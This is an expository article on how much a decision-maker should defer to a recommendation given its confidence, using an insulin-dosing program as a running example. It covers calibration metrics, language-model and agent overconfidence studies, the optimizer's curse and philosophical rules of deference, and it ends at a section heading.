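# Deference to recommendations under uncertainty: how confidence should set control

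## Recommendations, confidence and control: the basic terms

A recommendation is an action, value or target that a person or program proposes to a decision-maker who could choose otherwise. The decision-maker defers when she lets the recommendation shape or settle the decision in place of her own judgement. How much she should defer depends on how likely the recommendation is to be right and how far off it may be. Its confidence is a stated or computed measure of either. Decision theory, statistics, control engineering and epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge and belief) all have rules that connect confidence to deference. These rules sometimes conflict, partly because people developed them for different problems.

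The example used throughout is a man in hospital with type 2 diabetes who needs insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A dosing program reads his records and recommends 40 units for the next day. His doctor, who has read the same records, would have given 50. Clinicians already use similar programs. In *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software*, a 2026 survey of 190 clinicians, 65% reported using software that predicts doses from a patient's measurements. Most of them were pharmacists in academic hospitals and used it for antibiotics, so the figure across medicine is probably lower.

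### Whether 50 is a mistake

The two numbers alone are not enough to determine what the patient needs. The patient may need 40, 50 or 30, or the difference may be too small to matter.

The disagreement also means little, because doctors often disagree with each other about insulin. Nimri, Dassau and colleagues (2018), in *Adjusting insulin doses in patients with type 1 diabetes*, gave 26 physicians the same three weeks of data on 15 patients with insulin pumps and asked for new settings. Two physicians fully agreed on whether to raise, lower or keep a setting only 41% to 46% of the time. In roughly a tenth of the comparisons, one physician raised a setting that the other lowered. An algorithm's advice matched the physicians' about as often as they matched one another.

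Ten units is a wide gap, though. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, a 2023 study, an AI system's doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior physicians. Since one unit matters more on a small dose than on a large one, researchers also use percentages. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, counted a clinician's dose as agreeing with the experts' if it changed the dose in the same direction and came within 20%. If a program recommends 40 units and the doctor chooses 50, the difference is 25% of the program's dose but 20% of the doctor's, so it falls within that limit only when measured against the doctor's dose.

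Definitions of a prescribing error differ more fundamentally. In *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, Feather, Clarke and colleagues (2024) treated any deviation from the national formulary or local guidelines as an error, except that a dose was wrong only if it was more than 10% outside the recommended range. A dose more than 25% outside the range was a large error. If the only recommended dose is 40, a dose of 50 is an error and is exactly at the threshold for a large one. If the recommended range is 40 to 46, the same dose is less than 9% above it and is not an error.

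*Prescribing errors in children* and the 2026 review protocol *Prevalence and types of prescribing errors made by non-medical prescribers* instead use a definition by Dean and co-workers. It defines an error as an unintended reduction in the chance of timely, effective treatment, or an unintended increase in the risk of harm, compared with generally accepted practice. Under this definition, departing from a recommendation is not in itself an error.

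Dean's definition is more useful here, but it requires more information. Calling 50 a mistake would require some idea of what the patient needed and how far off the program tends to be. It would also require knowing what the doctor saw at the bedside that was missing from the records, and how much harm 50 does if 40 was right.

### Three forms of control

Control is how much a recommendation determines the final action, from no influence to full authority. It can take the form of a weight in an estimate, a share of a continuous action, or the right to decide.

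Weight is how much a recommendation counts in the final estimate. The doctor may treat the program's 40 as evidence about the dose her patient needs and average it with her own 50. Equal weights give 45, and more weight on the program gives a number closer to 40. Dosing software combines evidence in the same way. The program used in *A prospective feasibility study evaluating the implementation of model-informed precision dosing* (Bayraktar, Kaşıkcı and colleagues, 2026) uses facts such as body weight and kidney function to predict how a critically ill child will clear an antibiotic. When a blood measurement arrives, the program combines it with the prediction to revise its estimate for that child.

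Dividing control of a continuous action between the program and the doctor is different from averaging their estimates, even when the arithmetic looks the same. Over 24 hours, the program's 40 units is about 1.7 units an hour and the doctor's 50 is about 2.1. A pump could run at any rate in between, and the program's share could grow overnight and shrink at mealtimes. Closed-loop pumps, which adjust insulin continuously from glucose readings, give the program nearly all of the minute-to-minute control. Unlike an averaged estimate, which is someone's opinion about the right dose, a blended action reaches the patient even if nobody thinks the dose is right. For example, if the program's 40 units are meant for a light dinner and the doctor's 50 for an ordinary one, 45 units suits neither meal.

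The right to decide is the right to make the final decision. In Bayraktar and colleagues' study, the physicians kept this right, and the software's dose took effect only after they had checked it. A doctor with this right can override the program, which means deciding against its recommendation, but she may rarely do so. In the trial reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), doctors reviewed a program's insulin doses on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760.

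That figure can overstate the program's influence, because it counts both a doctor who changed her dose from 50 to the recommended 40 and a doctor who would have given 40 anyway. The program changed only the first doctor's decision. To measure influence, one has to know what the doctor would have done alone. In the study by He and colleagues, clinicians were asked for a dose before they saw the program's. Bayraktar and colleagues moved patients into the standard-care group for analysis if the software's dose matched standard care throughout. This is a reasonable way to isolate the software's effect, but it leaves out the cases in which the software was right to change nothing.

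### Departures from advice and missed targets

Deviation is the gap between a recommendation and what someone did, or between a target and what resulted. The doctor's 50 deviates from the recommendation by ten units. If the patient's glucose is then 200 milligrams per decilitre and the target range is 70 to 180, the outcome is 20 above the range. Either deviation can occur without the other, so the doctor could follow the recommendation exactly and still miss the target.

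In Ying and colleagues' trial, the rate at which doctors followed recommendations was much higher than the rate at which patients' glucose was in range. The doctors departed from only eight recommendations, about 1%, yet their patients' glucose was in range only 76.4% of the time. Eight departures are too few to explain why it was out of range for nearly a quarter of the time. In the trial's other group, whose doses senior physicians set without the program, glucose was in range 73.6% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some of the time out of range seems to be due to the disease and conditions on the ward, whoever picks the dose.

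Departing from a recommendation can still do harm. In *Prospective evaluation of a dynamic insulin infusion algorithm*, a 2019 study of two sets of dosing rules, staff departed from the prescribed infusion rate at about a fifth of glucose checks under either set. A departure preceded 8% of the markedly low glucose readings under the older rules and 40% under the newer ones. The 40% is about twice what one would expect if departures and lows were unrelated.

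Much of the research on dosing programs measures only the first kind of gap. *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?*, a 2026 review of drugs whose effective and harmful doses lie close together, found that most studies evaluated predictive accuracy and few showed a direct benefit to patients. He and colleagues' comparison with an expert panel has the same limitation. A dose that matches the experts' is good evidence that the program prescribes competently, but weaker evidence of what the patient's glucose will be the next morning.

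### What the doctor may be unsure of

Suppose the doctor is wavering between 40 and 50 units. She may be unsure of the facts, such as whether the patient's kidneys are clearing insulin slowly. She may know the facts but be unsure how the patient will respond, because patients with similar charts respond differently to the same dose. Or she may be unsure whether she and the patient prefer tight blood sugar control, with some risk of a dangerous low overnight, or looser control with less risk.

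Doubt about the facts calls for a measurement, since a blood test may settle them before anyone gives a dose. Doubt about the effect of insulin calls for a small dose and another check, since the patient's response is visible only after some insulin has gone in. Doubt about what the patient wants calls for a conversation, since a glucose reading can't show how much the patient minds low glucose.

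Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of uncertainty*, call these state, option and ethical uncertainty. They add a fourth type, state space uncertainty, for a person who cannot list all the possibilities. They argue that treating every type as uncertainty about the facts, for instance by treating "how this man responds to 50 units" as another fact with a probability, makes the uncertainty about the facts more severe. The dosing case supports their argument, because the program may have thousands of records on kidney function and none of this man on 50 units.

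When doctors disagree with diabetes software, the disagreement is often about the goal of treatment. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes* (2026), general practitioners resisted, because of cost and side effects, an AI model's proposal to swap one class of drug for another, though some thought it medically sound. In *Assessing physicians’ agreement and the completeness of the decision aid ‘arriba Diabetes’* (2025), doctors found the software's advice on how intensively to treat appropriate in 87% of consultations. Of the 13 disagreements with details, eight favoured tighter control and five looser. A program's high confidence that 40 units of insulin will bring glucose into a given range is little use to a doctor who would have picked a different range.

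### Numbers for the example

Probability here usually means a degree of belief. If the doctor's probability that her patient needs 40 units rather than 50 is 0.7, the number measures how strongly she believes it. She can hold that belief even about a patient she will treat only once.

Choosing a dose takes more than probabilities, because some mistakes are worse than others. A loss is a number for how bad a result is, and the expected loss of an action is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for simplicity, that the patient needs either 40 or 50 units of insulin. Too much can push his glucose dangerously low, so we assign a loss of 10 to giving 50 when he needs 40. Too little leaves his glucose high for a day, so we assign a loss of 4 to giving 40 when he needs 50. If the probability that he needs 40 is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for giving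 40 and 0.7 × 10 = 7 for giving 50.

A doctor inclined towards 50 is unlikely to put a probability of 0.7 on 40. Suppose she puts 0.4 on it. Giving 40 then has an expected loss of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and giving 50 has one of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should still give 40, even though she thinks 50 is more likely to be what he needs. Giving 50 becomes the better choice only when her probability for 40 drops below about 0.29. A doctor can therefore be right to follow a recommendation she thinks is probably wrong, and how low her confidence in it can be depends on the losses.

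The errors in the doses also vary in size, and variance measures this scatter. It is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. If the program's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 units, their variance is 5² = 25. If the doctor's unaided errors have a standard deviation of 10 units, their variance is 100. Precision is one divided by the variance, which gives 0.04 for the program and 0.01 for the doctor. The program is four times as precise, and this ratio sets the weights when the doctor combines the two doses into one estimate. A program whose doses were all exactly eight units too low would still have an error variance of zero, because variance and precision measure only scatter.

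Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Suppose the program recommends 40 units and gives a 70% probability that the needed dose is between 35 and 45. If the program is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 claims it makes with that probability are true. A stated probability can be far from the actual frequency, and this one is hard to check because nobody observes the dose a patient needed.

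### Why one number is not enough

If the program recommends 40 without stating its confidence, the doctor can't do most of these calculations. A second program might also recommend 40 but have errors with a standard deviation of 20 units, twice her own. She would have good reason to move most of the way towards 40 if the first program recommended it, but little reason to move if the second did. Since both recommend the same number, she needs to know their confidence to tell which recommendation deserves more weight.

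The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued in *The Probability of Induction* (1878) that to express a state of belief properly, "not one number but two are requisite": the probability, and the amount of knowledge behind it. In his example, someone hides one bean from a bag under a thimble, and we guess its colour by drawing others from the bag, putting each one back. After one white and one black, the chance that the hidden bean is black looks about even. After a thousand draws, half of them white, it still looks about even, but now we could bet on bean after bean and expect roughly to break even, an assurance that two draws could not give.

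The need for the second number can be disputed. For a single bet on a single bean, the fair odds are the same after two draws as after a thousand. On the orthodox Bayesian view, which represents all uncertainty by one set of probabilities, the extra knowledge shows up only in how little the next draw would change our minds. Hill (2016), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, sides with Peirce and adds that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it should play a role in the decision. On his view, a best hunch is enough for a wager between friends but not for climate policy. The dispute is over whether confidence should affect a choice in some way that expected loss does not already capture. It does not affect the doctor's case, since even an orthodox Bayesian needs both the estimate of 40 and the spread around it to calculate the expected loss from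 each dose.

In practice the second number tends to be crude. The software in Bayraktar and colleagues' study rates the fit between its predictions and the child's blood measurements as poor, intermediate or good, and clinicians can use the rating to judge how far to trust the next dose. In a study by He and colleagues, clinicians rated their own confidence from 1 to 10. After they saw the program's dose, their average rating rose from 7.18 to 7.79, a clear increase, while their average error fell from 1.14 units to 1.01, a change that could be due to chance. Neither scale defines its ratings as frequencies. A rating of 7 doesn't mean that the clinician expects to be right seven times in ten, so nobody can check it against how often she is right.

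## What a confidence figure measures and how it can mislead

Suppose the dosing program shows "70%" next to its recommendation of 40 units. The figure may mean that seven in ten such recommendations turn out well, which is what the doctor wants to know. It may instead measure how closely several models agreed, or how likely the software was to produce that particular wording.

### How programs and people arrive at a figure

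Many statistical models calculate a probability when they make a prediction. A model that predicts whether a patient's glucose will be in range tomorrow might output 0.7, which the patient's doctor can compare with what happens. A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities, so researchers often adjust for length, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Even the adjusted figure measures how likely the exact wording is. A model that might write either "40 units" or "forty units" splits its probability between them, although the dose is the same.

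Developers can also train several models, or draw several answers from one, and measure how much the answers differ. Ten models that all recommend between 39 and 41 units give more reason for confidence than ten whose recommendations range from 25 to 60. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) attributes disagreement between models to missing knowledge, which more data could supply, rather than to randomness in the task. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models can share a mistake. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had three AI models forecast whether they would succeed at each of 100 programming tasks. All three made the same forecast on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

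The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask it how sure it is. This doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, but the answer depends on how the user phrases the question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that a model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated even when its token probabilities are well calibrated, and the reverse.

Conformal prediction produces an interval instead of a probability. Suppose the program predicted the next morning's glucose for 99 past patients, and a statistician ranks its errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 40 milligrams per decilitre and the program predicts 150 for a new patient, his interval runs from 110 to 190. As long as he is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that his error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, the interval has at least a 90% chance of containing his actual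 glucose. This guarantee holds even if the program predicts badly, because larger errors produce wider intervals. But it is only an average over patients. If four patients in five have healthy kidneys, intervals that succeed for 95% of them and 70% of the rest will succeed 90% of the time overall. The doctor of a man with failing kidneys would then see an interval labelled 90% that has a 70% chance of containing his glucose.

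A person's own rating is harder to interpret. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Confidence*, Heckerman and Jimison propose treating it as a measure of how far her probability might move if she thought longer or learned more. In their example, a man's probability that a football team will win depends on whether the star player is suspended, whether the pitch is dry and whether the players get a bonus. His probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 across the combinations and averages 0.53. If he can bet $5,000 at even odds, betting now is worth $300 on average, and waiting until he knows all three facts adds about $140. Heckerman and Jimison do not claim that people have this calculation in mind when they rate their confidence, and most people probably don't.

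### Calibration and discrimination

Even a confidence figure that matches the frequencies exactly may be of little use. Suppose three programs each recommend doses for 100 patients and give a probability that each patient's glucose will be in range the next morning. For each program, 70 of the patients are in range.

| Program | Confidence given | Patients in range | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
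|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for all 100 | 70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% for 60, 40% for 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| C | 99% for 60, 80% for 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

Programs A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but Program A's doctor cannot tell which 30 patients to worry about, while Program B's doctor can spend her morning on the 40 patients at 40%, who include 24 of the 30 failures. Program C separates the patients exactly as B does, but its confidence figures are too high for both groups, so a doctor who took them at face value would rely too much on its doses.

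The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and results. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and the share that were right in each bin, and averages the differences in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |share right − average confidence|

For program C, this is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.214. The result depends on where the bins begin and end, and a program can bring it to zero by always reporting its average success rate, as A does.

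The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Program B's 70 right and 30 wrong predictions form 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right prediction has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, and 708 are ties, so the AUROC is (1,296 + 354) ÷ 2,100 = 0.79. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right prediction had higher confidence than every wrong one.

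The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she actually believes. The score reflects both properties, which is why C scores slightly worse than A even though it separates the patients far better.

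Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration in deployment, because a model that inflates all its figures equally keeps the same AUROC. They are right for a doctor who has no record of program C's past results, but a hospital with such a record can relabel C's 99% as 90% and its 80% as 40%, which makes C the same as B. No relabelling can do this for A. Kaddour and colleagues found the same problem with GPT-5.2-Codex. Recalibrating its forecasts cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but its AUROC was only 0.58, which recalibration does not improve. Poor discrimination is therefore the more serious defect wherever there are enough outcomes to recalibrate with.

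### When a less accurate adviser is more useful

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) calculated how much discrimination, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, helps a person who makes the final decision. In their model, an AI adviser is right with probability θ. Its confidence, on a log-odds scale, follows a normal distribution with a lower mean when the adviser is wrong than when it is right. d is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation, which is the same in both cases. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

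The person is right with a fixed probability c, and she knows both this and how often the adviser is right at each level of confidence. She does best to follow the adviser whenever its chance of being right is at least c and to keep her own answer otherwise. Her final accuracy is

c × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

with r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2, where logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The first square bracket is how often she keeps her own answer, and the last term is how often she follows the adviser and it is right.

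Suppose a decision-maker is right 55% of the time. If an adviser is right 66% of the time but its confidence is uninformative, her best option is to always follow it, which makes her right 66% of the time. An adviser that is also right 55% of the time would raise her accuracy to 77% if its confidence had an AUROC of 0.99. The two advisers are equally useful when the less accurate one has an AUROC of about 0.80. Below that, she should prefer the more accurate adviser.

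Li and Steyvers tested the model on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. After each answer, participants saw an AI adviser's answer and confidence and could change their own. Each person made 100 judgements with one of five advisers. The last column below shows the formula's result for a person who is right 55% of the time.

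| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People did better with the 55% adviser than with any of the 66% advisers whose AUROC was 0.89 or lower, and all three differences are unlikely to be due to chance. They also gained less from the 66% advisers with informative confidence than the formula allows, which is unsurprising because the formula describes someone who uses the confidence perfectly.

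The result holds only if the person does better than guessing. Otherwise she should always follow the adviser, and only its accuracy matters. The formula also assumes that she is as accurate when the adviser's confidence is low as when it is high. That is reasonable for a simulated adviser in a dot-counting task, but the doctor and the dosing program use the same records, and a confusing chart may lead both to err. She would then gain less by relying on her own judgement when the program's confidence is low. Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how far to trust the adviser's confidence, whereas the doctor sees only a glucose reading the next morning.

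### The option that looked best

A program may compare many doses and recommend the one with the best predicted result. Its prediction for that dose will tend to be too optimistic, even if its predictions for each dose are right on average. A dose can rank first because it is better or because the program overestimated its result, and choosing the top dose selects for both. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

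Suppose several doses are equally good and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The dose with the highest estimate is overestimated by about 0.85 on average when there are three doses and by about 1.54 when there are ten, which are the expected largest values of three and ten draws from a standard normal distribution. If the program estimates the share of the day that glucose will be in range, and its errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest estimate among ten equally good doses will be almost 8 points too high on average.

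The curse weakens when some options really are better, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler's first simulated figures for this case were wrong, but the corrected figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) show the same pattern. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a study of language models that repeatedly test and adopt changes to themselves, gives the average overstatement as (1 − v) × σ × κ, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, v is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected largest draw, which is 1.54 for ten options. If the true values of the ten doses vary as much as the errors in their estimates, v is one half and σ is √2, so the overstatement falls from 1.54 to 1.09.

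A program can have the same problem with only one option if it reports that option only when it looks like an improvement. In an example from the same paper, a change is harmful by one standard deviation of the measurement error. Most measurements show harm, but those that show a benefit overstate the change's true effect by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. A dosing program that alerts the doctor only when its dose looks better than hers would overstate the advantage of its dose in the same way.

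In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the program moves each estimate towards the average of all of them before comparing the options, moving noisier estimates further. If v is one half and the estimates are equally noisy, each moves halfway. The program still picks the same dose, but its predicted benefit is now right on average. The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others, for example if few past patients received 70 units. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its author and a co-author used the same kind of analysis in a paper a year after Smith and Winkler's.

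*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a cruder correction for choosing among a language model's responses. The method subtracts a multiple of each response's uncertainty from its score, then picks the response with the highest adjusted score. This guards against freak high scores, but if the multiple is too large, the program will pick a familiar option over a better one.

### How reliable language models' confidence is

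Developers seldom report how well calibrated their language models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the published reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They also point out that the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant tends to worsen its calibration, even when its accuracy improves.

Independent tests show wide differences between models. One of them, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing among the four options and always giving 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

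ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score ties with the winner's to three decimals. Their human volunteer is better evidence that accuracy and good confidence come apart. With internet access and a minute per question, the volunteer got only 70.5% right, against Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.7%, yet had a Brier score of 0.105.

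A newer model can still be badly overconfident. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant files, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Confidence that hardly varies doesn't help a reader choose which answers to check, so this model had both program A's problem and program C's. Claude Fable 5 did much better. It stated 90% or more for 97 answers, with an average of 94.5%, and 94.8% of those answers were right. Sánchez's automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their format, so the true gap between confidence and accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably somewhat smaller.

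Forecasts about whole tasks have been worse. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, models reviewed finished code and estimated the probability that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73% against an actual success rate of 35%, Gemini 3 Pro's was 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 61% against 27%. The estimates were also barely better than chance at separating working code from broken code (AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58). Asking the models to look for bugs first lowered their confidence. For Gemini and Claude, their confidence fell further on broken code than on working code, though with 100 tasks chance could explain the difference.

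### How errors build up over a long task

An agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps) can fail even if each step is likely to succeed. If 20 steps each have a 95% chance of success and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Failures are rarely independent, so multiplying the confidence figures for each step can overstate or understate the chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that both depend on one coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so an agent that gives 50% for each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives 25% for the whole task, but the true figure is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

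They then measured the effect with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that all 20 would be right in 49% of runs, but all 20 were right in 62%. Errors were concentrated in some runs, while others had none. Multiplying the model's stated confidences is riskier, because any overconfidence compounds. In a separate test on chains of four questions, calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.20 on single answers to 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains.

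Asking the agent about the whole task avoids the multiplication, but the answers can also be inaccurate. On the household tasks, Qwen's forecasts of success were 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. By then most of the runs that were going well had finished, and the model had not lowered its forecasts enough for those that remained. The number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the model's forecasts did, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.53.

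A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUROC of 0.29, so its forecasts tended to be higher when it failed. After recalibration, its calibration error was almost zero, but only because it gave nearly the same low probability every time, like program A. On the same tasks, Qwen's first mistake came on average about a third of the way through a run, and its stated confidence in that action was 86%. Only a tenth of the runs with a mistake went on to succeed.

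In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer hard research questions by searching the web. The models' stated confidence at the end separated correct from incorrect answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents changing course. On one set of questions, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs, and confidence in an abandoned search has little to do with the final answer.

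Kaddour and colleagues' models remained near chance even after finishing the work. The tasks may explain the difference. A research agent can check at the end whether its answer fits every clue, whereas code can look correct and still fail a test the agent never sees.

Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model at each step for confidence that matched the eventual outcome. On simulated household tasks, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it remained much weaker at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognising which tasks will fail is enough for deciding whether to hand over a task, but deciding whether to stop a run in progress requires telling good attempts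 from bad ones.

### Cases unlike the training data

All of these figures describe the cases they were measured on. Conformal prediction's guarantee explicitly requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the program's errors are normally distributed and its intervals cover 90% of patients on the ward where the hospital tested it. If errors are twice as large among patients taking steroids, which raise blood glucose, the same intervals will cover only about 59% of them, but the program will still print "90%". An agent's successive steps are not exchangeable either, because each depends on what came before.

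In a second condition, Sánchez's study made the task harder by having the models find the relevant files among many irrelevant ones, though it did not test material unlike their training data. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 89% to 78%. Its confidence reflected some of the added difficulty, since it gave fewer answers at 90% confidence or more, but those answers were now right 88.9% of the time at an average confidence of 93.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, while its confidence barely changed. Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers came with confidence of 80% or more, or about half under more lenient grading.

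The more informative signal can also change with the task. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence predicted success on short research questions better than the number of steps did, while for the two small models on household tasks the step count was clearly better. A correction that carries over between tasks may be possible. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that a simple model trained on features of an agent's whole run improved calibration and discrimination on new kinds of task without retraining.

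A hospital would still do well to check the dosing program's confidence figures on its own patients. If it checks 100 patients for whom the program stated 70% confidence, the observed success rate could differ from the true rate by about nine percentage points in either direction through chance alone. A sample of 100 is enough to detect a gap as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but detecting a gap of five points would take several hundred patients.

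## When to let another party decide

Suppose the hospital has checked the dosing program's confidence figures on its own patients and found them accurate. The doctor could then adopt the program's probabilities and choose the dose herself, or she could let the program choose. Philosophers have worked out conditions for both, usually for an "expert" that may be a person, a program or a body of evidence. They have shown that it can be reasonable to let an expert decide without adopting all of the expert's probabilities.

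### Adopting an expert's probabilities

The simplest rule is Reflection: on learning an expert's probabilities, adopt them. If the program's probability that the patient needs 40 units is 0.7, the doctor's becomes 0.7 too. In symbols,

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q)

where π stands for the doctor's probabilities, P for the expert's (whatever they turn out to be), ρ for one set of probabilities the expert might have, and q for any claim.

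Reflection fails for experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose Alice wants to defer to whichever of two specialists, Bob and Carol, is the better judge of insulin doses. Bob assigns probability 0.8 to his being the better judge and 0.2 to Carol's being the better judge. If Alice supposes that Bob is the better judge, her probability for that claim must be 1. She then can't follow Reflection, which requires her to adopt all of Bob's probabilities, including his 0.8 for the same claim.

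In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call experts modest if they admit that someone else's judgment may be better than their own. They point out that nobody can follow Reflection if they think the expert might be modest. This makes Reflection far too strict, since admitting that a colleague may be better doesn't make a specialist's advice on insulin any worse.

Several philosophers therefore proposed New Reflection, which tells Alice to adopt the probabilities Bob would have if he learned that he was the expert:

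π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ)

Once Bob learns this, his 0.8 becomes 1 and the contradiction disappears. But New Reflection allows too much, as Dorst and colleagues show with a case that has only two possible states. In dosing terms, suppose the patient needs either 40 or 50 units and the doctor thinks the two equally likely. The program gives 40 a probability of 0.2 if he needs 40, and 0.8 if he needs 50. The program is modest because it gives most of its probability to the state in which its figures would be swapped.

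A doctor who knows this pattern can work out the right dose from the program's figures, since a figure of 0.2 for 40 means that the patient needs 40. The program would reach the same conclusion if it learned its own figures, so the doctor satisfies New Reflection. But letting the program choose would be worse than ignoring it. The losses used earlier were 10 for giving 50 when the patient needs 40 and 4 for giving 40 when the patient needs 50. The program always picks the wrong dose, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If the doctor ignored the program and gave 40, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 4 = 2.

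### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues instead define deference in terms of decisions. A person defers to an expert if they would prefer to have the expert make any decision for them, assuming that both want the same things. Dorst and colleagues then look for the relation between the person's probabilities and the expert's that makes this preference reasonable.

In an earlier paper, *Evidence*, Kevin Dorst proposed a candidate rule called Trust. When a person learns that the expert's probability for a claim is at least some value, their own probability should be at least that value. The rule also covers probabilities conditional on a further claim, but it is slightly too weak. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible states in which a person satisfies Trust but expects to lose on a bet that the expert would accept in every state. The bet pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on the state.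 The expert's expected gain is at least 0.3 in every state, while the person's is −0.26.

Their repair, Total Trust, covers estimates of quantities as well as probabilities of claims:

E_π(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

Here E_π is one's own expected value and E_P is the expert's. Let X be the number of hours the patient's glucose will be in range tomorrow. If the doctor totally trusts the program and learns that its expected value for X is at least 18, her own expected value for X will also be at least 18. Likewise, if she learns that the program's expected value is at most 18, hers will be at most 18.

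The words "at least" keep Total Trust free of Reflection's contradiction. A modest expert who learns that her own estimate is high has, if anything, a reason to raise it. So when her estimate reaches the threshold, the doctor's can too, without having to match hers.

Suppose a better program assigns 40 a probability of 0.9 when the patient needs 40 and 0.2 when he needs 50. The doctor, again undecided between the two doses, totally trusts this program but does not satisfy Reflection, because a figure of 0.9 would make her certain that he needs 40. The same losses give a threshold of about 0.29, so the program always gives the dose he needs. Its expected loss is zero, compared with 2 for the doctor on her own.

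### Why trust, delegation and accuracy go together

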